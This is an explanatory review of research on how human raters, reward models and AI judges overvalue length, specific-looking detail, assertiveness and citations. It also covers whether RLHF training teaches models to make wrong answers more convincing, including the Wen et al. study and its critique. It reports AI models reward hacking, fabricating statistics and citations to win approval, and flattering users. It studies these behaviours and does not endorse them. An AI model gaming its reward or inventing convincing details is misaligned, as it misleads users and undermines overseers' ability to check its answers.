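If being correct adds 1.0 to an answer's score and each specific-looking detail adds 0.2, whether or not it is true, then a bare right answer scores 1.0 and a wrong answer with six invented details scores 1.2. Raters would prefer the wrong answer about 55% of the time, even though they value accuracy enough to pick the right one 73% of the time when both answers are equally detailed.

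A right answer with the same six details would score 2.2, so this scoring doesn't favour mistakes as such. But when the model doesn't know the right answer, it has no easy way to gain the 1.0 for being correct, while it can always gain another 0.2 by inventing a date. Being right will also count for less if raters can't check the answers. If it added only 0.4, two invented details would make up for being wrong.

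Even a small lead in score can have a large effect, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for where this training ends up if it runs to its optimum. It implies that training multiplies the odds of the model writing *a* rather than *b* by

exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) / *β*),

where *β* controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If *β* is 0.1, a lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A model that was equally likely to write either answer in the example would then write the wrong one 88% of the time.

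### When is a preference for detail a mistake?

Raters often have good reason to prefer a detailed answer. Someone with a burn needs to know to hold it under cool running water for 20 minutes, not just to cool it. So if raters tend to pick longer or more specific answers, it may only be because those answers are better.

Raters' preference for detail is a bias if they still favor the more detailed of two equally good answers, or if it leads them to pick the worse one. To test for this, researchers need to vary the amount of detail while keeping quality constant. In practice they usually keep correctness constant because it is easier to measure, but two correct answers can still differ in usefulness. The most convincing test is to have raters choose between a detailed wrong answer and a brief correct one.

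### What human raters choose

For a test in *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, in about 50 or 100 words and with different numbers of factual errors. They checked the answers by hand. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 "experts" (people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country) and two language models. Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the same preference formula on a different scale. Converted back into probabilities, the ratings imply these results against a correct 50-word answer, with ties counting as half a win:

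| Chance of beating a correct 50-word answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words, correct | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| 100 words, one minor error | 65% | 65% | 86% | 77% |
| 100 words, several minor errors | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| 100 words, several major errors | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |

The top row isn't clear evidence of bias, because a longer answer about stress can include more good advice and the judging criteria included the level of detail. The crowd workers' preference for long answers with several major errors is much harder to defend. In their ratings, doubling the length of a correct answer added 121 Elo points, while removing the major errors from a long answer added only 66. Careless reading alone doesn't explain this, since people picking at random would have chosen each answer half the time.

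The experts forgave one minor error but usually rejected answers with major ones. The figures are rough because the experts made only 200 comparisons across twelve kinds of answer.

#### Assertive wording

Raters may also miss errors because of how an answer sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write in different styles, such as a cautious one or one that was to sound "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" written. Crowd workers then marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked some of the answers themselves.

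| Share of answers marked as containing a factual error | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious style | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive style | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If the researchers were right, the crowd workers reported errors at more than half the true rate in cautious answers, about a fifth in ordinary ones, and less than a tenth in assertive ones. The researchers' percentages seem to come from only 50 to 60 answers per style, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. But the crowd workers reported fewer errors in assertive answers even though there is no sign that those answers contained fewer.

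Technical language didn't have a similar effect. Crowd workers marked errors in 4.4% of answers written in complex, technical language, while the researchers found errors in 18.6%. For answers in simple language, the figures were 5.1% and 25.0%.

A separate group rated the overall quality of the answers. Their ratings correlated with how assertive the answers seemed (0.68) and how complex they seemed (0.53). This is weaker evidence of bias, because good answers may also sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell the direction of the influence.

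#### Citations, and raters who know the subject

On a public site for comparing AI search tools, people preferred answers with more citations even when the citations were irrelevant. *Search Arena* (2025) estimated how strongly each kind of citation was associated with winning a comparison. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported a claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

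Researchers seem to judge answers more carefully. *SciArena* (2025) collected their votes on answers to scientific questions and found that they preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Length also mattered less to them, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33 in Search Arena.

Even that may overstate how much they cared about length. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these votes and found that length had no clear effect after adjusting for the range of sources and how much content each answer had that the other lacked. The researchers who voted preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. A one-standard-deviation increase in citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points.

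Knowing the subject is a likely reason for the difference, but the two sites also had different questions and AI systems, which could explain it too.

### Adjusting rankings for style

A preference for longer answers can also change which models seem best. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, people ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site then ranks the models by their results. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site adjusted these rankings for style by adding a term to the preference formula:

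P(A beats B) = σ(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γz*).

Here *β*_A and *β*_B are the strengths of the two models (unrelated to the training setting *β*), *z* is the difference in style between their answers, and *γ* is how much that difference matters. The adjustment covered length, headers, bold text and lists.

Length mattered far more than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249 compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time against an equally strong model. That advantage is modest in any one vote, but adjusting for style changed the rankings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment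 Matter Too?*

The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer. If a model writes longer answers because it includes useful explanations of its reasoning, the adjustment may unfairly lower its score. LMSYS acknowledges this and notes that its analysis is observational, so it doesn't hold answer quality constant.

### Reward models can exaggerate what raters like

Reward models may learn a much stronger preference for length than the raters had. In a set of human comparisons studied in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. But when a reward model trained on those comparisons scored answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also describes the length bias in human preference data as consistent but modest.

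A reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut because length is easier to detect than correctness. In a study by Singhal and colleagues, the original reward model predicted raters' choices 61.5% of the time. This fell to 52.6%, close to guessing, when they balanced the training data so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones. Some of the drop may be because balancing left less data to learn from, but length seems to have been a large part of what the model had learned.

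They then used the reward model to train a language model, whose average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To see why its answers scored higher after training, they compared answers of similar length from before and after. Only 2% of the gain in score remained, so nearly all of it came from longer answers. In two other datasets, one labelled by website votes and the other by an automatic method, 53% and 27% of the gain remained.

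The researchers also replaced the reward model with a simple rule that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. The resulting model beat the original in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as the one trained with the reward model (58%). However, the judges were language models, which may also favour length. The rule must also have changed something besides length, because its answers averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons.

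#### Rewriting the same answer

None of those results hold quality constant. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to change one feature at a time. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of answers, with three people per pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with the scores from four reward models.

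The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but most people preferred it in only 33.7%. For versions with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models didn't reward jargon, but they marked it down much less often than people did. Adding lists and other structure raised an answer's score in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred the structured version about as often.

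The reward models favoured vague answers over specific ones in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. This is the most surprising result because it goes against the invented example. In this test, the vague answer touched briefly on many aspects of a topic, while the specific one covered one aspect in more depth. One vague answer about a field of research had headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges" but little under them. So reward models may favour answers that look thorough even when they give few precise facts.

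These comparisons also have limits. The three people who judged vagueness were the researchers themselves. The rewriting didn't always change only one feature. In an example of added length, the longer answer about exercise also mentioned jogging, 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, which made it more specific. The study measured agreement with people's preferences, not whether the preferred answer was true.

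#### Holding correctness constant

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a prominent benchmark. They used school maths problems, where it is easy to lengthen a solution without changing whether it is right. Each model scored a wrong solution against a right one. The right solution was either about 171 words long or padded to about 477. An unbiased reward model should pick the right solution equally often in both cases.

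An older reward model did better when the right solution was long. Several newer ones did worse, apparently because their developers overcorrected when selecting training data to remove a preference for length. These newer models sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a long right one, whereas the usual complaint is that reward models favor long answers.

The bias against hedging was more consistent. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers to questions in maths and other subjects. All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge, even though the hedged version would be less misleading. Adding the hedge to right answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

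### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models in place of human raters, because the models are faster and cheaper. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early test of these models as judges, padded answers with repetitive lists. Every model tested sometimes rated the padded answers higher, though GPT-4 did this far less often than the others.

The two language models in Wu and Aji's experiment were better than crowd workers at rejecting answers with major errors, but they gave length even more weight than people did when the errors were minor. GPT-4 sometimes chose a long answer with several major errors over a short correct one, even after pointing out the errors.

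Judges can also reward specificity itself. *OffsetBias* (2024) calls this "concreteness bias", a tendency to find answers more credible when they cite authorities, give numbers or use technical terms. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) says the harm comes from not checking whether those details are true. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) benchmarks concreteness and length bias separately, which should make it easier to tell the two apart.

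It isn't clear how general this bias is. *BiasScope* (2026) searched automatically for biases in one small judge model and found that the model preferred specific answers, but also concise answers and simple explanations. These preferences can conflict, so the judge's choice may depend heavily on the question.

Hou and colleagues compared four language-model judges with the human researchers on the same scientific answers. A wider range of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points when the language models judged, but by only 1.8 when the researchers did. The language models couldn't open the sources, so they gave more credit for something they had no way to check. At least two of them also strongly favoured longer answers. An instruction meant to counter this changed no more than 3% of their decisions.

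However, some of the apparent bias towards length may disappear when researchers hold correctness constant. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), two judges chose between long and normal-length passages that all contained the right answer. They chose the long passage between 40% and 55.5% of the time, which was not a significant preference.

### Correcting reward models

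One way to correct a reward model is to change the comparisons it learns from. Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers that raters had rejected, rewrote them to be longer, vaguer or heavier in jargon, and kept them labelled as the worse answer. This gave the reward model more training examples in which these features didn't make an answer better. Across the five features they tested, its disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but the 3.4-point drop for length was small enough to be chance. Disagreement about structure rose slightly.

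Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal calculations instead. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, *h*, before turning it into a score. The researchers averaged these lists for long right answers and for short right answers, and took the difference as a direction, *p*, that represents length. They then removed that direction from every answer:

*h*_new = *h* − (*p*·*h*)*p*.

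This reduced length bias both in reward models that had favoured long answers and in those that had penalised them, without making the models noticeably less accurate. It also reduced the bias against hedging, but worked less well for more complicated biases, such as a preference for agreeing with the user. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects reward models without retraining them, both for length and for formatting features such as bold text and exclamation marks.

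Some tests now set style against accuracy. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, which contains right and wrong answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. In its hard cases, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that relies on length will do badly on them, though it will do well when the right answer is longer. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses human votes instead, collecting 1,000 comparisons in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting.

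Passing such tests may not be enough, because removing one shortcut can lead a model to use another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its answers got shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Training it without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. In the invented example, a penalty might cancel the 0.2 for each detail while leaving a reward for sounding sure. A simpler reason may also be that hedges add words, which a length penalty discourages.

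Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting these biases and concluded that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it or overcorrected. They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show this, because a model trained on the corrected reward may write answers unlike any in the set. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two models, or to select among their answers, and then checking how correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user have changed.

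## Does training on human ratings make wrong answers more convincing?

Since raters sometimes approve wrong answers, training a model towards their approval could make its wrong answers more convincing, even if nobody intends it. Wrong answers that fool raters score higher than those that don't, so training makes them more common. Besides favouring long answers, people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user to a correct one, according to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023).

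But training on ratings could also produce more right answers, so people might accept fewer wrong answers in total, even if each one was harder to spot.

### Testing the idea on people

The best-known test is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at ICLR 2025. It studies a kind of reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in its reward instead of doing the task better. Getting a high score from a reward model with a bad answer is fairly easy, and often harmless because people can see that the answer is bad. The researchers tested whether answers that wrongly earn a high reward in training also fool people.

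The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, on a reading task. Each question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments in one set-up (the "task-specific" reward) and on votes from Chatbot Arena in another (the "general" reward).

For a programming task, the researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B to write Python. They didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they used a rule that imitated raters. Programmers in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's results correlated with human ratings at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between human raters.

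Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. The programmers could write and run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
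|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely improved. With the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025).

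Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This rules out the possibility that the later mistakes were harder to spot only because the questions were harder. It leaves about 100 questions per task, enough to make a rise of 24 points unlikely to be chance.

Readers' greater willingness to accept answers can't explain the whole result. The reading model was correct about half the time, so someone who accepted every answer would have been wrong in about 50% of cases. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, readers were wrong in 58.5% of cases, which is worse than guessing.

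Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained. They didn't seem to be trying less hard, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. But the passage would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so readers with more time might have caught many of the errors.

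For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and people's false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing and left many readers unsure. This fits the idea that persuasiveness comes from rewarding approval, though the comparison used only 160 of the 250 questions.

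### Better evidence, or worse code?

The reading model invented evidence for its answers even before the training, but readers found its evidence more convincing afterwards. One question was what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals, which are free to read. Before training, the model answered in general terms that publishers would have more money to invest. After training, it cited estimates that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one, and gave figures for Australia, including one of 0.03% of GDP. One reader agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

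Wen and colleagues describe these statistics as fabricated. At least one of the studies named in the answer, by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan, is real, so part of the problem may be that the figures didn't support the chosen answer, since a national economic gain doesn't show that publishers will have more funds.

The later arguments also contradicted themselves less. In one case, the earlier model began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which readers noticed. The later model defended one wrong answer throughout. Readers in other experiments also used contradictions to catch mistakes, so removing them could make errors much harder to see without adding any detail. The researchers found these patterns by reading examples and didn't measure how specific the arguments were, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from details.

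After training, the wrong programs had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that do one job) and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. Programmers relied on their own simple tests instead, and the wrong programs often passed them, so detailed explanations had little to do with the programming result. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

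### What went wrong in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had meant to build on this work, published a critique on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, and it later appeared on the ICLR 2026 blog track. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they reproduced the rise in reward without a rise in accuracy, but found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original researchers had also released their model from before this training, and even that model answered B in 88.5% of cases.

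They traced this to the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set lacked enough information to settle the question, so a model would usually have to guess.

The reward models had even less information. Neither had access to any of the passage while scoring answers, so they could assess whether an argument sounded good but not whether it matched the story. In the task-specific set-up, the reward model had also been trained without the passages. As in the invented scoring example, a model could still raise its answers' scores by adding impressive details.

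The critique's claim that the paper didn't mention these choices is a little too strong, because a table in the appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the inputs for the model being trained, which was given part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out what happened.

The faults in the programming task were milder. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could have encouraged dense programs, which are harder to check. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result, and they didn't rerun that experiment.

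#### The corrected experiment

They corrected and reran one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward. This time they gave both the model and the reward model the full story. That required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the model give its reasoning before its answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

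With enough information, the same general kind of training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy fell from about 52% to 50%. This seriously weakens the claim that Wen and colleagues had found what happens under a "standard RLHF pipeline".

But the rerun had no human evaluators, so it didn't test whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Suppose they had, by as much as in the original experiment. Out of 100 answers, people would accept about 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and about 20 of the 28 wrong ones afterwards. They would accept fewer mistakes overall, even though they would be much more likely to accept any given mistake. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether someone cares more about the total number of errors or about being able to catch them.

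A further experiment makes the cause less clear. The researchers kept the new model and instructions but restored the two main faults, shortening the passages and withholding the story from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but there was no reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling while the reward rose. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to those faults. The new model or the new instructions must have mattered too.

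Their definition is also narrower than the original claim by Wen and colleagues, which was that people approved more answers while accuracy hardly changed. If a model's reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance, it could still be getting better at fooling people, and only a human study would show this.

Chandna and colleagues say they didn't do more partly because computing power was limited, since each run needed eight high-end chips for about three days. They think training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead in theory, and that this has happened in commercial products, though there it came from users' reactions rather than hired annotators' judgements. They question how often the incentive affects ordinary training, and by how much.

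#### The original authors' reply

In a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original authors say the flaws in their reward models were part of the design. They describe the trained models as "model organisms", systems that researchers build to study a particular problem. They note that they never told the models to deceive anyone or trained them on examples of deception. They also argue that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

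They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. Real raters often have to judge claims they can't check, so it's reasonable to study raters with limited information. This justification is weaker for this reward model, because the readers in the experiment could at least search the passage for three minutes. Chandna and colleagues add that in the earlier work it imitated, judges had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

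The reply does little to justify shortening the passages for the model being trained. A company that couldn't fit a document into its model would probably choose shorter documents rather than train the model on questions it couldn't answer. The reply also describes the study quite differently from the original paper, which said that the behaviour "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". Other researchers understood the study that way, and *The Policy Cliff* calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration".

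The original paper's models did become more accurate when the reward was correctness, a point in the paper's favour that neither side discusses. If that training used the same shortened passages, the reading model could still learn something about which answers were right, but did not learn it from the flawed reward.

The experiment still seems to be decent evidence for the narrower claim that training can make a model's wrong answers much more convincing to people in a hurry when neither the model nor the reward can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This situation isn't purely artificial, because ordinary chatbots get questions they can't answer and raters miss errors. But the rises of 18 to 24 points shouldn't be used as estimates for ordinary training.

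### Does it happen when the judge sees everything?

A Google DeepMind experiment with a larger model avoids the missing-passage problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each question and the full solution, then judged whether the final answer was correct. The trained model's reward was the share of eight such judgements that called its answer correct.

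Accuracy rose from slightly below the judge's 66.7% to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge also became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge. So this kind of failure doesn't require withholding information from the judge. It may be enough for the model to become better at the task than its judge.

The pattern may also explain why the results for smaller models disagree. Early in training, a model may gain most by getting more answers right. Once those gains run out, it can raise its score only by making wrong answers more acceptable. A short training run could then show higher accuracy, while a longer one shows reward hacking. This explanation is a guess, and the judge here was an AI system, which may not be fooled in the same way as people.

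### Are the remaining mistakes just harder to see?

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of two open models from successive stages of training. The stages included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and then direct preference optimisation, which trains it on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. Three AI systems acted as raters, judging whether answers were right, with and without the model's reasoning.

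Accuracy rose a lot during training, by up to 56 points on a set of school maths problems. The raters' ability to judge answers from the reasoning hardly changed overall, but it got worse for wrong answers after preference training. One comparison used wrong answers from the model Tulu 3.1 8B that the raters had accepted when they saw only the answer. Once they could read the reasoning, the raters rejected 71.7% of these before preference training and 60.2% after it.

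Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes faulty reasoning more fluent and so removes clues to the errors. But the later model also made its mistakes on different questions. Training may have removed the careless mistakes, and the ones left would tend to be subtler. The original experiment avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same questions, and it would be useful to know whether the drop remains when that is done here. The AI raters agreed moderately well with 19 undergraduates on a small sample of maths answers, but the students didn't compare the different stages of training.

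*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline with human judges when the model was rewarded for correctness. The researchers trained a small model that can read images, then asked ten people to look for errors in its descriptions of pictures. People caught 70% of the errors from the original model and 60% after training. The test used only 100 image-sentence pairs per model, so the difference could be due to which pairs the researchers happened to use. If the decline is real, raters' weaknesses can't be the cause, because the reward didn't include raters' approval.

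Pang and colleagues also trained a version with larger penalties for mistakes on questions that people had found hard to check. People caught 77.2% of its errors, and it was also more accurate on the hard-to-check questions. So a model can become more accurate without its errors becoming harder to spot, at least for simple claims about pictures.

### Do models learn to invent specifics?

Rewarding persuasion directly seems to increase invented claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. When the listener was stubborn, fabricated claims on cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The listeners weren't people, however, and ordinary chatbot training doesn't reward persuasion so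 directly.

In political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots could become substantially more persuasive when a reward model chose, at each turn, the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This is some evidence for one step in the hypothesis, that a learned reward can capture what persuades real people, although persuasion was again the stated goal.

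*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied more ordinary feedback training and found that it raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark about marketplaces, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading someone with true statements. Higher satisfaction doesn't show that people believed wrong answers, so these results are clearer evidence of a change in the text than of an effect on people's judgement.

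The evidence on invented citations is hard to interpret. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve versions of open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% for models with further training. Asking for citations made the further-trained models fabricate much more and the base models slightly less.

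That looks like a learned habit of appearing well sourced, but it could also come from learning to follow instructions. A base model may ignore a request for references, while a trained one tries to provide them and makes some up when it runs out of real ones. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking as the cause is "possibly, but not proven." Proving it would take an experiment that changed the reward during training.

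#### Commercial chatbots

The clearest known failure in a commercial chatbot involved flattery. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o extremely agreeable, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). When someone said they felt like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how training can exaggerate raters' preference for agreement, much as it can exaggerate their preference for longer answers.

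Users can often recognise flattery, and AI companies usually notice it eventually. Convincing wrong answers would be harder to find, because they can also fool the developers who check a model's answers. The lack of a famous case is therefore only weak evidence that such answers are rare.

### What would settle it?

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that both sides of this dispute need, a human study of models trained without the faults. The model and the reward model should both be given the whole passage, and the researchers should train several copies to check that the result isn't an accident. They should also train otherwise identical models with different rewards, such as ratings from people in a hurry, ratings from people with plenty of time, and the correct answers. If the problem comes from raters' mistakes, training on the hurried ratings should make wrong answers most convincing.

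New evaluators would then judge right and wrong answers from before and after training. As in the original study, the researchers should calculate the false positive rate from questions that the model got wrong both times. They should also report how many right answers the evaluators accepted, so that readers can calculate how well the evaluators told right answers from wrong ones. To connect the result to detail, the researchers could count the names, figures and quotations in each argument and check which were true.

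This would take more questions than the original study had. Detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 45% to 55% would require about 390 judgements of wrong answers from each version. If the trained model is right 72% of the time, it would have to answer at least 1,400 questions to get 390 different ones wrong. The judging is more manageable, since the wrong answers would take about 40 hours to judge at three minutes each.

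## What helps people see through a detailed wrong answer?

An explanation can help people reject a wrong answer if checking it takes much less effort than working out the answer from scratch. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case for this, with five studies and 731 participants.

Each participant had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit, and some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so people who saw the route could catch the mistake by tracing it, without solving the maze.

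In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the highlighted route followed wrong suggestions less often, and their overall accuracy rose. The reported effect is 1.74, apparently on the log-odds scale. That would divide the odds of following a wrong suggestion by about 5.7, lowering a 50% chance to about 15%. The route made no clear difference in small mazes (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25).

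Other participants got a route in words, such as "left, up, right, up". These directions were as specific as the highlighted line, but people had to trace them square by square. They followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation. So in this experiment, specific detail helped people catch mistakes only when it was also easy to check.

### Is it worth checking?

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results in terms of effort and benefit. People can accept the AI's suggestion with almost no effort, or they can engage with the task by solving the maze or checking the route. They will engage if the benefit seems worth the effort, though they may not weigh this consciously.

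In a simple version of this account, checking always reveals a mistake and lets the person correct it. If the AI is right with probability *a* and a right answer is worth *b*, checking is worthwhile when it costs less than

(1 − *a*)*b*.

If an AI is right 80% of the time, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents when a right answer earns 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when it earns one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these two bonuses on 114 people, who followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. If the AI were right 99% of the time, checking for the 50-cent bonus would be worth only half a cent, so people have less reason to look for the remaining mistakes as models improve.

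In another study, 76 people could give up some of their pay to see the AI's route. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. People seem to value explanations more when the explanations save them more work.

The most dramatic result came when the line showing the suggested route turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. But a program that can change the line's colour at a wall could also reject the route itself, without needing a person to catch the mistake. Everyone had also practised with feedback, which may have taught them what a crossed wall meant.

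Few real tasks have explanations as easy to check as a line on a maze. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vasconcelos acknowledges this and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

### Detail that only looks checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. It also argues that, for a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached it.

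Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't, and in the remaining three they did better even without explanations. This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable, presumably knowing how each study had turned out.

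Even a poor AI can be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine one that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who is 80% accurate alone and can instantly tell when the AI is right would reach 82% accuracy by accepting its correct answers and solving the rest themselves (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82).

Two of their examples show that similar explanations can differ in how well they help a reader check an answer. In the first, an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that states this. In the second, it calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader can confirm in both cases that the highlighted words are in the source, but only the sentence about Ulm is enough to show whether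 the AI's answer is right.

A detail is therefore useful for checking an answer if the check is easy and is much more likely to succeed when the answer is right than when it is wrong. The second condition is the likelihood ratio again, applied to the result of the check. Many negative reviews include some praise, so finding the praise tells the reader little. A route that avoids every wall can't lead to a wrong exit, so finding one proves the answer. The date of the cockroach's flight meets neither condition, because checking it requires a search and even the correct launch date for Sputnik 10 wouldn't show that a cockroach was on board.

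Extra detail of the wrong kind doesn't help people see through a wrong answer. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a perfect route to one of them doesn't show whether another is closer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

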